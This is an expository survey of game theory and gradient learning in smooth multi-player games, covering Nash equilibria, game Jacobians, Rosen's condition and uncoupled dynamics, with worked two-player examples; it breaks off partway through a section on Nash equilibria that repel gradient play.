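# Second-order stable Nash equilibria in differentiable games, and whether gradient learning converges to them

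## Smooth games, Nash equilibrium and learning by gradient steps

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, from which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Players who start elsewhere may or may not reach one. One natural way to study whether they do is to have each player repeatedly adjust its choice by a small step in the direction that lowers its own loss, and see where the players end up.

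In games with continuous choices and smooth losses, some Nash equilibria attract players who learn by gradient steps, others repel them, and some points that attract them are not Nash equilibria. Second-order stable (SOS) equilibria are Nash equilibria with an extra curvature property that makes nearby learners get closer to the equilibrium at every step, provided the steps are small.

### Differentiable games

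A differentiable game has n players. Player i controls a vector of real numbers x_i and tries to minimise its loss f_i. Each loss depends on the joint choice x = (x_1, …, x_n), so one player's move can change the other players' losses. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) requires only that the losses have continuous second derivatives. The losses need not be convex (bowl-shaped), and the choices need not lie in a bounded set. With a single player, the game reduces to minimising one function.

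Much of the recent interest comes from machine learning. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces artificial examples, such as images, while another learns to tell them from real ones. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, treat this as a two-player differentiable game in which each player chooses one network's parameters.

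Economists usually write games in terms of payoffs, which players maximise, but this report uses losses, which players minimise. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so a "negative definite" matrix condition in a paper on payoffs becomes "positive definite" here. Some papers on losses include the minus sign of the gradient descent step in their matrix, and then "stable" means that its eigenvalues have negative real part.

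A joint choice x* is a local Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its loss by a small change to its own choice while the others keep theirs fixed. The definition covers only small changes because global equilibria are hard to find. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) compare finding a global Nash equilibrium between neural networks to finding the global minimum of a neural network's loss, but say it is much harder. Without convexity, a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

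At a local Nash equilibrium, each player's own gradient, the slope of its loss in its own variables, must be zero. Each player's own Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss in those variables, must have no negative eigenvalue, since otherwise the player could lower its loss by changing them slightly. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the own gradients are zero and every own Hessian is positive definite (all eigenvalues above zero), the point is a local Nash equilibrium and is called a differential Nash equilibrium.

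### Gradient play

Stack the players' own gradients into one long vector:

ξ(x) = (∇₁f₁(x), …, ∇ₙfₙ(x)).

In gradient play all players step at the same time, each down its own gradient:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g ξ(x(t)),

where g > 0 is the step size. Player i needs to know only how its own loss responds to its own variables. It treats the others as fixed while it computes its step, although they are moving too. Players with unequal step sizes multiply different rows of the problem by different constants, which can matter a good deal, but a common g is enough for now.

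As the step size g shrinks to zero, the discrete steps of gradient play become the continuous flow x′ = −ξ(x), where the prime denotes the time derivative. The flow is easier to analyse and predicts how gradient play behaves when g is small. Both have the same rest points, the zeros of ξ. Every interior local Nash equilibrium is a zero of ξ, but not every zero is a local Nash equilibrium, because a player's gradient is also zero at a local maximum of the function it is minimizing.

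### Why the group is not descending anything

When a single player minimises a loss by gradient descent with small enough steps, the loss measures progress because it falls at every step until the gradient vanishes. Several players learning at once have no such measure in general. For example, let player 1 choose x with loss xy and player 2 choose y with loss −xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, because when y = 0 player 1's loss is zero whatever x is, and likewise for player 2 when x = 0. Here ξ = (y, −x), and the flow x′ = −y, y′ = x runs in circles around the origin.

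No function φ can decrease steadily along this flow, because the players return to their starting point after each lap, and φ returns to its starting value. In particular, ξ is not the gradient of any function φ. If it were, then ∂φ/∂x = y and ∂φ/∂y = −x, so the mixed second derivative of φ would have to equal both 1 and −1.

With finite steps, gradient play spirals outward instead of circling the origin, because each step follows a tangent to the circle and ends outside it. For any step size g, one round multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + g², so a smaller step slows the growth but doesn't stop it. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) starts at (1, 1) with g = 0.1, and the distance grows from 1.41 to about 3.83 in two hundred steps.

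This behaviour also occurs outside contests. Any smooth dynamical system in n variables is the gradient flow of some n-player game: each player controls one variable, and their loss is the negative integral of that variable's component of the system with respect to that variable. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) gives two examples. The Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a permanent cycle, is the flow of a two-player game, and the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, is the flow of a three-player game.

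The exceptions are potential games, in which ξ is the gradient of a single function φ, so the players together descend φ even if none of them knows what it is.

### The game Jacobian and a family of small games

The derivative of ξ, called the game Jacobian J, separates the well-behaved cases from the others. Its block in row i and column j records how player i's gradient changes with player j's choice. The diagonal blocks are the players' own Hessians, and the off-diagonal blocks describe how the players interact. Block (i, j) comes from f_i and block (j, i) from f_j, so the two need not be transposes of each other, and J need not be symmetric. For a single function, J would be an ordinary Hessian, which is always symmetric. When players can choose any real values, a game is a potential game exactly when J is symmetric everywhere.

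Two players with one number each are enough to show almost everything that can happen. Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y, with losses

f₁ = (a/2)x² + bxy,  f₂ = (d/2)y² + cxy.

Their own gradients are ax + by and cx + dy, so

J = [[a, b], [c, d]],

written row by row. The number a is the curvature player 1 feels in its own variable, and b is the amount by which each unit of y tilts player 1's slope; d and c do the same for player 2. Every two-by-two matrix is the Jacobian of some game in this family, which is why Mazumdar and colleagues could use it to build counterexamples. The origin is always a zero of ξ. It is a Nash equilibrium exactly when a ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0. The interaction terms b and c play no part in that, because each player judges the origin with the other's variable held at zero.

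They matter a great deal for the motion, and splitting J makes their role visible. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. In the small family,

S = [[a, (b+c)/2], [(b+c)/2, d]],  A = [[0, (b−c)/2], [(c−b)/2, 0]].

Let δ be the displacement from a zero of ξ. Close to that point ξ is approximately Jδ, so the flow is approximately δ′ = −Jδ, and the distance changes at the rate

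d/dt (½|δ|²) = −δᵀJδ = −δᵀSδ.

The antisymmetric part drops out because the number δᵀAδ equals its own transpose, which is −δᵀAδ since Aᵀ = −A, so it must be zero. According to *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), S determines the instantaneous change in distance to the equilibrium, and A only rotates the players around it. In the game xy against −xy, S is zero and only A remains, so the players circle the equilibrium.

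### The eigenvalue test

Whether the players converge to the equilibrium depends on the eigenvalues of J. If v is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue z, a displacement along v evolves under δ′ = −Jδ as e^(−zt) v. Its size is proportional to e^(−Re(z)t), where Re(z) is the real part of z. A nonzero imaginary part makes the displacement rotate.

If every eigenvalue of J has positive real part, every small displacement dies out exponentially and the zero is an attracting point. If some eigenvalue has negative real part, displacements in the corresponding direction grow and a typical nearby start moves away. In *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) use the Hartman–Grobman theorem to extend these results from the linear approximation to the true game. The theorem applies when no eigenvalue has real part exactly zero.

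The test is inconclusive when a real part is zero, because convergence then depends on the terms the approximation left out. For example, in a one-player game, the losses x⁴ and −x⁴ both have zero second derivative at the origin, but gradient descent approaches the origin on x⁴ and moves away from it on −x⁴.

For two players who each choose one number, the eigenvalues solve z² − (a + d)z + (ad − bc) = 0, so their sum is a + d and their product is ad − bc. Both have positive real part exactly when a + d > 0 and ad > bc.

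### How large a step is too large

The flow takes infinitely small steps, and actual learners do not. In gradient play the displacement obeys δ(t+1) = (I − gJ)δ(t), where I is the identity matrix, so an eigenvalue z of J becomes the multiplier 1 − gz. The displacement shrinks along that direction when |1 − gz| < 1. Write z = p + iq. Then

|1 − gz|² = (1 − gp)² + (gq)² = 1 − 2gp + g²(p² + q²),

which is below 1 exactly when

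g < 2p/(p² + q²) = 2 Re(z)/|z|².

Gradient play needs |1 − gz| < 1 for every eigenvalue z, so the step size g must be below the smallest of the bounds. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues derived this bound in 2018 and completed the argument with Ostrowski's theorem, a standard result on repeated maps. The theorem implies that gradient play in the full nonlinear game converges from every starting point close enough to the equilibrium if all the multipliers 1 − gz lie strictly inside the unit circle. If the real part p of any eigenvalue is negative, |1 − gz| exceeds 1 for every positive g, and no step size makes the equilibrium stable under gradient play.

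For example, when a = d = 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.5, player 1's best response is x = −y/2 and player 2's is y = x/2, so the two agree only at the origin. The eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.5i, so |z|² = 1.25 and the bound on the step size g is 2/1.25 = 1.6. With g = 0.1, the players move from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.05), and each step multiplies their distance from the origin by √0.8125, or about 0.90. After twenty steps, about an eighth of the distance remains. At g = 1.6 the multiplier has size exactly 1, so the players stay at a constant distance from the origin. For larger g they diverge.

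Suppose the interaction is ten times stronger, with b = 5 and c = −5, and nothing else changes. S is still the identity matrix, so the flow approaches the origin as fast as before. But the eigenvalues are now 1 ± 5i, and the bound on the step size drops to 2/26, about 0.077. A step of 0.1, which was well within the earlier bound, now multiplies the distance to the origin by √1.06 each time, so the players spiral outwards. When the imaginary part q is large, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/q².

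*The Numerics of GANs* (2017) identified this as an obstacle to training adversarial networks by simultaneous gradient steps, which may need to be extremely small even where convergence is guaranteed. Convergence can be slow even with the best choice of g. For a single conjugate pair, the best step is p/|z|², half the bound, and the distance to the equilibrium is then multiplied by |q|/|z| at each step. This factor is 0.45 in the mild game and 0.98 in the strongly coupled one. Gidel and colleagues prove more generally that an eigenvalue close to the imaginary axis forces slow convergence at any step size.

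### Three tests that can disagree

For a single minimiser, one matrix settles the matter. The Hessian of its loss is positive definite or it isn't, and if it is, the point is a strict local minimum, gradient descent converges to it, and the distance shrinks on the way. With several players those properties come apart, and each needs its own test at a zero of ξ:

- The own Hessians decide whether the point is a local Nash equilibrium, and positive definiteness of all of them (a > 0 and d > 0 in the small family) is sufficient.
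- The eigenvalues of J decide whether the point attracts gradient play, which it does if all of them have positive real part (a + d > 0 and ad > bc).
- The symmetric part S decides whether an interior point is an SOS equilibrium, a notion that Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, introduced under the name "second-order stationary", and the requirement is that S be positive definite (a > 0 and ad > ((b + c)/2)²).

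The condition on S is the most demanding of the three, so an SOS equilibrium also passes the other two tests. If S is positive definite, so are its diagonal blocks, which are the players' own Hessians. If Jv = zv for a nonzero vector v with conjugate transpose v\*, then Re(z)|v|² = v\*Sv > 0, so every eigenvalue of J has positive real part.

None of the reverse implications holds. A Nash equilibrium can repel gradient play, and a point can attract gradient play even if some player would gain by moving away from it alone. *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (2026) cautions that, in general, the eigenvalue condition certifies the stability of the coupled motion, while a claim about Nash equilibrium needs separate second-order conditions for each player.

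The least obvious of these gaps is that an equilibrium can be attracting without being SOS. Let a = d = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, so that player 2 ignores player 1 while player 1 responds strongly to player 2. Each player's own Hessian is 1 and both eigenvalues of J are 1, so the origin is an attracting Nash equilibrium. But S = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the origin is not SOS. Starting at (1, −1), the flow first moves away from the origin, from a distance of 1.41 to about 1.95, and then converges to it. This can also happen in nonlinear games. Mahesh and colleagues construct one between two hunters that has two attracting Nash equilibria, and S has a negative eigenvalue at both.

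## 1965 to 2016: convergence in well-behaved games, and a local test for the others

Long before anyone trained neural networks against each other, economists knew of a class of games in which gradient learners reliably reach the equilibrium. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied games in which each player's loss is convex in its own choice (the "concave" in the title refers to payoffs). Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium if the players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets.

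A game in which each player's loss is convex in that player's own variable may have several Nash equilibria. One example is the game with losses (a/2)x² + bxy and (d/2)y² + cxy, where a = d = 1, b = c = 2, and both players choose numbers between −1 and 1. Each loss is strictly convex in its owner's variable, yet (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are all Nash equilibria. Rosen's second condition limits how strongly the players affect each other, which convexity for each player separately does not.

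### Rosen's condition

Give each player i a positive weight r_i and stack the weighted own gradients:

ξ_r(x) = (r₁∇₁f₁(x), …, rₙ∇ₙfₙ(x)).

In terms of losses, Rosen's condition, diagonal strict concavity, is that for some choice of weights

(x − y)ᵀ(ξ_r(x) − ξ_r(y)) > 0 for every two different joint choices x and y.

When all the weights are 1, the game is strictly monotone. It is monotone if the left side only has to be at least zero, and strongly monotone if the left side is at least μ|x − y|² for some constant μ > 0.

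A matrix test is easier to check. The Jacobian of ξ_r is RJ, where R is the diagonal matrix that multiplies each player's rows by that player's weight. With v = x − y, the left side of the condition is the average of vᵀRJv over the segment from y to x, and vᵀRJv depends only on the symmetric part of RJ. So the condition holds whenever RJ + (RJ)ᵀ is positive definite everywhere. The encyclopaedia article *Concave game* lists this result as Rosen's fifth theorem. With unit weights, the test requires S to be positive definite at every point, whereas the SOS condition requires this only at the equilibrium.

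Rosen's condition implies that the Nash equilibrium is unique. Suppose x\* and y\* are both Nash equilibria, and each player's set of choices doesn't depend on the others' choices. At x\* no player can lower its loss by moving towards y\*, so ∇ᵢfᵢ(x\*)ᵀ(yᵢ\* − xᵢ\*) ≥ 0 for every i. Multiplying each inequality by that player's weight and adding them gives ξ_r(x\*)ᵀ(y\* − x\*) ≥ 0. The same argument at y\* gives ξ_r(y\*)ᵀ(x\* − y\*) ≥ 0. Adding these two inequalities gives (x\* − y\*)ᵀ(ξ_r(x\*) − ξ_r(y\*)) ≤ 0, which contradicts Rosen's condition unless x\* = y\*.

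Rosen also modelled play away from equilibrium, as a system of differential equations for the players' choices. The same inequality controls the gradient flow x′ = −ξ(x). Measure the distance to x\* with the players' weights, as D = ½ Σ r_i|x_i − x_i\*|². Then

D′ = −(x − x\*)ᵀξ_r(x) ≤ −(x − x\*)ᵀ(ξ_r(x) − ξ_r(x\*)) < 0

whenever x differs from x\*. The middle step uses ξ_r(x\*)ᵀ(x − x\*) ≥ 0, the equilibrium property again. At the edge of a player's set, the flow drops the part of the motion that points outwards, which would only have increased D. So D falls all the way to zero from every starting point.

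With finite steps, convergence also depends on the step size g. Suppose the game is strongly monotone with constant μ and has no boundaries, and that ξ changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. One round of gradient play then multiplies the squared distance to x\* by at most 1 − 2gμ + g²L², which is below 1 when g < 2μ/L². In the strongly coupled game with a = d = 1, b = 5 and c = −5, μ is 1 and L² is 26, so the bound is 2/26, which matches the eigenvalue test.

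The weights matter in the earlier game with a = d = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, whose origin attracts gradient play without being SOS. Giving player 2 five times the weight of player 1 makes the symmetric part of RJ equal to [[1, 2], [2, 5]], which is positive definite, so x² + 5y² falls steadily even while x² + y² grows. When two players each control one number, suitable weights exist exactly when a > 0, d > 0 and ad > bc.

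With three players that equivalence breaks down. Let

J = [[1, 2, 2], [2, 1, −2], [−2, 2, 3]].

Each player's own curvature is positive, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. The eigenvalues, 3 and 1 ± 2i, have positive real parts, so it attracts gradient play. But no weights satisfy Rosen's condition, because the weighted block for players 1 and 2 has symmetric part [[r₁, r₁ + r₂], [r₁ + r₂, r₂]], whose determinant is always negative. If player 3's action were fixed, the other two players would drift away from the equilibrium. Rosen's condition rules this out, because a game that satisfies it still does so for any subgroup of players when the others' actions are fixed.

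The condition also excludes every game with more than one equilibrium, and every game in which some player's loss curves downwards in that player's own variable. Neural networks routinely violate it. The game with losses xy and −xy is monotone but not strictly monotone, and its players circle instead of converging. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, extended the condition to prove uniqueness in some other concave games.

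### Dropping convexity: the n-sided condition

*Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026) replaces convexity with a weaker requirement on each player's loss. This requirement builds on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality from optimisation, which requires a function to be steep wherever it is far above its minimum. A function can satisfy the inequality without being convex, and gradient descent still converges to the global minimum at a geometric rate.

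Let V_i(x) be the amount player i could save by switching to its best response while the others stay put. The n-sided PL condition is

|∇ᵢfᵢ(x)|² ≥ 2μ_i V_i(x) for every player i and every x,

with constants μ_i > 0. Chao and Etesami also assume that the gradients are Lipschitz (they change at a bounded rate), that every player always has a best response and that the game has at least one Nash equilibrium. If a player's own gradient is zero, the inequality forces V_i to be zero too. Every zero of ξ is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a global one, so learners in these games can't get stuck at a point that some player would want to leave.

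There may be several equilibria, however, and some may repel gradient play. In one of Chao and Etesami's examples, both players have the loss (x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)². With y fixed, this is a quadratic in x with curvature at least 4, and the same holds in y with x fixed. The Nash equilibria are (1, 1), (−1, −1) and the origin. At the origin J = [[4, −8], [−8, 4]], which has eigenvalues 12 and −4, so gradient play moves away from it along the diagonal x = y, toward one of the other two.

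Their convergence results concern random block coordinate descent, in which one randomly chosen player at a time takes a gradient step. They track the total V = Σ V_i, which is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. A step by player i lowers V_i but may raise the others' V_j, the amounts they could save. Suppose that, to first order and summed over the players' steps, the increase in the others' V_j is at most a fraction κ < 1 of the decrease in the players' own V_i. Then, if the steps are small, V shrinks in expectation by a constant factor per step.

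The n-sided condition alone doesn't guarantee that κ is below 1, and without that guarantee the speed of convergence can vary a lot. When both players have the loss (x + y)², convergence is geometric. Adding exp(−1/(x − y)²), which is extremely flat near the line x = y, to this loss keeps the n-sided condition but makes convergence slower than any geometric rate.

Plain descent can also fail to reach an equilibrium. Chao and Etesami construct a two-player game in which both losses are close to (x − 1)² + 4xy + y², plus small sine and cosine terms. Without those terms, J is [[2, 4], [4, 2]], with eigenvalues 6 and −2. The only equilibrium is a strict saddle, and random block descent doesn't reach it. Their modified algorithm converged to it at a geometric rate from every start they tried. The algorithm combines each player's gradient with a correction for that player's effect on the others,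 and in one of its three cases the chosen player descends V. It also converged faster and more steadily than two benchmarks in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much of the same good to produce.

This repair requires more information than plain gradient play, in which each player needs only its own loss function. To descend V, a player must also know how its choice affects the amount by which the others could reduce their losses, which depends on their loss functions and best responses.

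### Two players, two actions

Even in the simplest finite games, players with that limited information may never settle. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, let two players with two actions each adjust their action probabilities by gradient steps. Let α and β be the probabilities that players 1 and 2, respectively, pick their first actions. A player's action probabilities form its mixed strategy, and when players choose mixed strategies, the finite game becomes a differentiable game on the unit square.

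Each player's expected loss is linear in its own probability, so its own curvature is zero. In the loss convention the game Jacobian is

J = [[0, −u], [−w, 0]],

where u measures how much player 2's behaviour shifts player 1's preference between its two actions, and w the reverse. The eigenvalues are ±√(uw), which leaves three cases. If u or w is zero, at least one player has a constant preference, and both end on the boundary of the square. If uw > 0, the point where both gradients vanish is a saddle, and the players move away from it until they reach a Nash equilibrium on the boundary, typically a corner. If uw < 0, the eigenvalues are imaginary and, away from the boundary, the players run around ellipses.

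Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, belongs to the last case. The ellipses are circles around (½, ½), the only Nash equilibrium. If the players start far enough out, their strategies hit the edge of the square, slide along it, and end up on the largest circle that fits inside.

Singh and colleagues proved that if the strategies don't converge, each player's average payoff still converges to its payoff at a Nash equilibrium. Along an ellipse, α and β differ from their central values by a cosine and a sine of time. The expected payoff contains only α, β and their product, and the cosine, the sine and their product all average to zero over a full lap, so the average payoff over a lap is the payoff at the centre. The result also holds for finite steps if the step size falls over time, for example as k^(−2/3) at step k.

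This is a weaker guarantee than reaching an equilibrium. At almost every moment of the cycle, at least one player could do better by changing its strategy. The proof also relies on the geometry of a square, where each player's strategy is a single number.

### Uncoupled learning and its limit

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether any other rule could do better with the same information. They call a learning rule uncoupled if the change in player i's choice may depend on everyone's current choices and player i's own loss function, but not on the other players' loss functions. Such a rule has the form xᵢ′ = Fᵢ(x; fᵢ). Gradient play is uncoupled, and so are many rules that don't resemble it, since Fᵢ need not lower player i's loss.

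They consider games with a single Nash equilibrium and require a rule to converge to it from every starting point. They also require all eigenvalues of the derivative matrix of F at the equilibrium to have negative real part, which is the stability condition for the flow x′ = F. No uncoupled rule meets both requirements for every such game, or even for every game in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of one particular game.

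In that game, two players each choose a point in a disc, and player i's loss is |x_i − φ(x_j)|², the squared distance to a function φ of the other's choice. Near the centre φ(z) = 2z, so each player wants to be at twice the other's position. Each loss is strictly convex in its player's own choice and the centre is the only equilibrium, but J has eigenvalues 6 and −2 there, so the centre repels gradient play. The game uses a disc because on an interval any continuous φ with slope 2 at the centre creates more equilibria. On a disc, φ can avoid this by rotating points near the rim.

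The argument is easiest to follow along a single coordinate, with player 1 at x and player 2 at y.

1. Suppose x is player 1's best response to y₀. Replace player 2's loss by |y − y₀|², so that player 2 always wants to be at y₀. The new game has its only equilibrium at (x, y₀), so the rule must be at rest there, and F₁(x, y₀) = 0. Player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 2's loss, so F₁(x, y₀) = 0 in the original game too.
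2. Near the centre the best response to y is 2y, so F₁(2y, y) = 0 for all small y. Differentiating gives ∂F₁/∂y = −2p, where p = ∂F₁/∂x.
3. In the modified game player 2's rule is at rest at y₀ whatever x is, so the derivative matrix is triangular and p is one of its eigenvalues. Stability requires p < 0.
4. The same reasoning for player 2 gives a number q < 0. In the original game the derivative matrix is [[p, −2p], [−2q, q]], whose determinant is −3pq < 0. One eigenvalue must be positive, so the equilibrium is unstable.

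On the actual disc, p and q are two-by-two blocks, and Hart and Mas-Colell reach the same conclusion from the characteristic polynomial of the four-by-four matrix.

Their second example is a finite game introduced by the economist James Jordan, in which three players have two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to randomise evenly. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability from ½ to a nearby value and leaves the other two at ½. Player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must be at rest at every such value, which means ∂F₁/∂x₁ = 0. The same holds for the other two players. The derivative matrix therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and can't all have negative real part.

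The obstacle is that players don't know each other's losses, and it disappears in games where a player's own loss determines the others'. In two-player zero-sum games, for instance, each player's loss is the negative of the other's, and some uncoupled rules converge. Combining randomness with memory also helps. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by the same two economists, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one, if there is one. Later impossibility theorems cover wider classes of rules.

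### Rules with extra memory

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes that a rule's only state is the current joint choice. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan showed in 2005 that an uncoupled rule can converge in Jordan's game if each player also has variables that store information about the past, which makes the rule higher-order.

Under their rule, each player reacts to a forecast of its losses. Player i sees ℓ, the vector of current losses of its actions, and keeps a smoothed copy z that follows z′ = λ(ℓ − z). When λ is large, λ(ℓ − z) is close to the rate of change of ℓ, so the forecast ℓ + γλ(ℓ − z) approximates the losses a time γ ahead. In discrete time, with suitable constants, the forecast is the current loss vector plus its latest change, which is the idea behind optimistic gradient methods.

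Jordan's game shows why this works. At the equilibrium J has eigenvalues 1 and −½ ± 0.87i, so plain gradient play spirals away. With perfect anticipation the displacement satisfies δ′ = −J(δ + γδ′), so each eigenvalue z of J gives a growth rate of −z/(1 + γz). For the complex pair, this rate has negative real part once γ exceeds ½. For large λ the smoothed copy adds a second growth rate, close to −λ(1 + γz), which has negative real part while γ is below 2. The equilibrium therefore attracts nearby play when λ is large and γ is between ½ and 2.

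Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium — Except When They Do*, proved a general version for games in which each player's loss is a sum of pairwise interactions. For every isolated equilibrium in which all players give positive probability to all their actions, some uncoupled higher-order version of gradient play converges to it from nearby starting points. The proof treats each player as a controller that receives only its own signal, and uses a theorem from control engineering on when such controllers can jointly stabilise a system. The same rule still converges if the payoffs change slightly. In a simulation of Jordan's game, one anticipating player was enough to make two plain gradient learners converge.

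But someone has to fit the rule to the game. Toonsi and Shamma also proved that any linear higher-order rule that stabilises Jordan's game fails in a copy of it in which player 1's payoffs are multiplied by some positive constant m. Multiplying payoffs doesn't change anyone's preferences or the equilibrium, but it changes how fast player 1 reacts. Player 1's signal passes through players 2 and 3 before it returns, and because of this delay, a large enough m always pushes an eigenvalue into the unstable half of the plane. A small enough m does too. One of their example rules works for m between about 0.113 and 3, and fails at 0.1 and at 5.

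In a coordination game, where two players both win if they pick the same action, J has a real negative eigenvalue at the evenly mixed equilibrium. Anticipation can't stabilise this equilibrium, because one growth rate stays positive whatever γ and λ are. Toonsi and Shamma show that any linear higher-order gradient rule that does stabilise it must be unstable on its own. When they gave one such rule a constant signal in favour of the second action, the player ended up always playing the first.

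*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extended the positive result to all finite games that satisfy a regularity condition, which almost all do, and to players who observe only the payoff they receive. It also gave pairs of four-player games for which no single higher-order rule can work in both. The two games have the same payoff matrices, but in one the players influence each other in a ring and in the other they do so in two pairs. The derivative matrix of one game is the other's after an odd number of column swaps, so the determinants have opposite signs. Two stable matrices of the same size have determinants of the same sign, so a given rule can make at most one of the two equilibria stable.

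### Differential Nash equilibria

These results concern whether players reach an equilibrium. In a game without convex losses, it is hard even to tell whether a given point is one, because the definition compares a player's loss there with its loss at every nearby alternative. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2013), in *Characterization and computation of local Nash equilibria in continuous games*, gave a test that uses only derivatives at the point itself, and developed the theory in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014).

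The points that pass are the differential Nash equilibria, with zero own gradients and positive definite own Hessians. To see that such a point is a strict local Nash equilibrium, hold everyone except player i there and let player i move by a small vector v. Its loss changes by

½vᵀH_i v + (terms much smaller than |v|²),

because the first-order term is zero. If m is the smallest eigenvalue of the own Hessian H_i, the first term is at least (m/2)|v|². So for small enough nonzero v the change is positive, and player i loses by moving. The argument applies to each player in turn, and at no point do two players move together.

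When one agent minimises a function, a positive definite Hessian also guarantees that the minimum is isolated. Ratliff and colleagues use an example to show that the corresponding test for games does not guarantee this. Betty and Sue live in adjoining rooms, and each pays for heating and is affected by the temperature next door. Their losses are x²/2 − xy and y²/2 − xy. Each player's best response is to match the other, so every point on the line x = y is a Nash equilibrium. All of these points pass the test because each player's own curvature is 1, but none is isolated, and J = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] has determinant zero.

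A differential Nash equilibrium is nondegenerate if J is invertible there. Nondegenerate equilibria are isolated. By the inverse function theorem, ξ is one-to-one near such a point, so no other nearby point has ξ = 0. They are also structurally stable, meaning that a small, smooth change in the losses moves the equilibrium slightly but doesn't make it vanish or split. By the implicit function theorem, the new ξ has exactly one zero near the old one, and the own Hessians stay positive definite there because they vary continuously. Structural stability matters to anyone who estimates players' losses from data or designs incentives to steer players to a chosen equilibrium. The line of equilibria in the heating example is not structurally stable, since replacing Betty's term −xy with −kxy, where k is arbitrarily close but not equal to 1, removes every equilibrium on the line except the origin.

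When the own Hessians are zero, an arbitrarily small change to the losses can destroy a Nash equilibrium. Let the losses be x⁴ + xy and y⁴ − xy. The origin is a strict Nash equilibrium, since player 1's loss is x⁴ when y = 0 and player 2's is y⁴ when x = 0. It isn't a differential Nash equilibrium, because both own Hessians vanish there. The flow still converges to it, with the distance falling roughly as 1/√t. Subtracting εx² from the first loss and εy² from the second, for any ε > 0, makes each player's loss curve downwards at the origin, so the origin is no longer a Nash equilibrium. It also repels the flow, because the eigenvalues of J there are −2ε ± i.

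Such cases are rare. In games with finitely many variables, every local Nash equilibrium is generically a nondegenerate differential Nash equilibrium. Here, "generically" means for an open and dense set of games, so the property survives small changes to the losses, and every game without it has games with it arbitrarily close by. A rough proof starts by adding a small linear term to each player's loss, which shifts ξ by a constant. By Sard's theorem, J is invertible at every zero of the shifted ξ for almost every shift, so the zeros are isolated points. A further small change moves them off the thin set where some own Hessian is singular. An own Hessian at a local Nash equilibrium can't have a negative eigenvalue, so once it is nonsingular it is positive definite.

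The general theorem doesn't cover zero-sum games, which form a thin set within all games. Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) proved the corresponding result for them in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*. Finite games are another thin set, and the conclusion fails for them. Each player's expected loss is linear in that player's own probabilities, so the own Hessian is zero everywhere in matching pennies and Jordan's game, and changing the payoffs cannot make their mixed equilibria pass the test.

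The differential test uses only the diagonal blocks of J, which are the players' own Hessians. Requiring J to be invertible also involves the other blocks, but it only rules out a zero eigenvalue and doesn't restrict the signs of the others. In the heating example with −kxy in Betty's loss, J = [[1, −k], [−1, 1]] has eigenvalues 1 ± √k for positive k. The origin is a nondegenerate differential Nash equilibrium at both k = 0.9 and k = 1.1. It attracts gradient play at 0.9, but at 1.1 it is a strict saddle, which gradient learners almost never reach. Ratliff and colleagues therefore guarantee local convergence of the gradient flow only to nondegenerate equilibria that are also stable.

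## 2018 to 2020: Nash equilibria that gradient learning avoids, and attractors that are not Nash

The guarantee by Ratliff and colleagues does not cover what gradient learners do near unstable equilibria, or near zeros of ξ that are not equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues studied both cases in a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2020. In general-sum games, gradient learners can be attracted to points that are not Nash equilibria, and some Nash equilibria do not attract them. Two games from the quadratic family are enough to show this.

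### A Nash equilibrium that repels

The earlier game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, now without limits on the players' choices, has losses x²/2 + 2xy and y²/2 + 2xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because a and d are positive, but J = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] has eigenvalue 3 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue −1 in the direction (1, −1).

Suppose the players are at (ε, −ε) for some small ε > 0. Player 1's slope is ε − 2ε = −ε, so it increases x, and player 2's slope is ε, so it decreases y. Each player responds more strongly to the other's displacement than to its own, so both move further from the origin.

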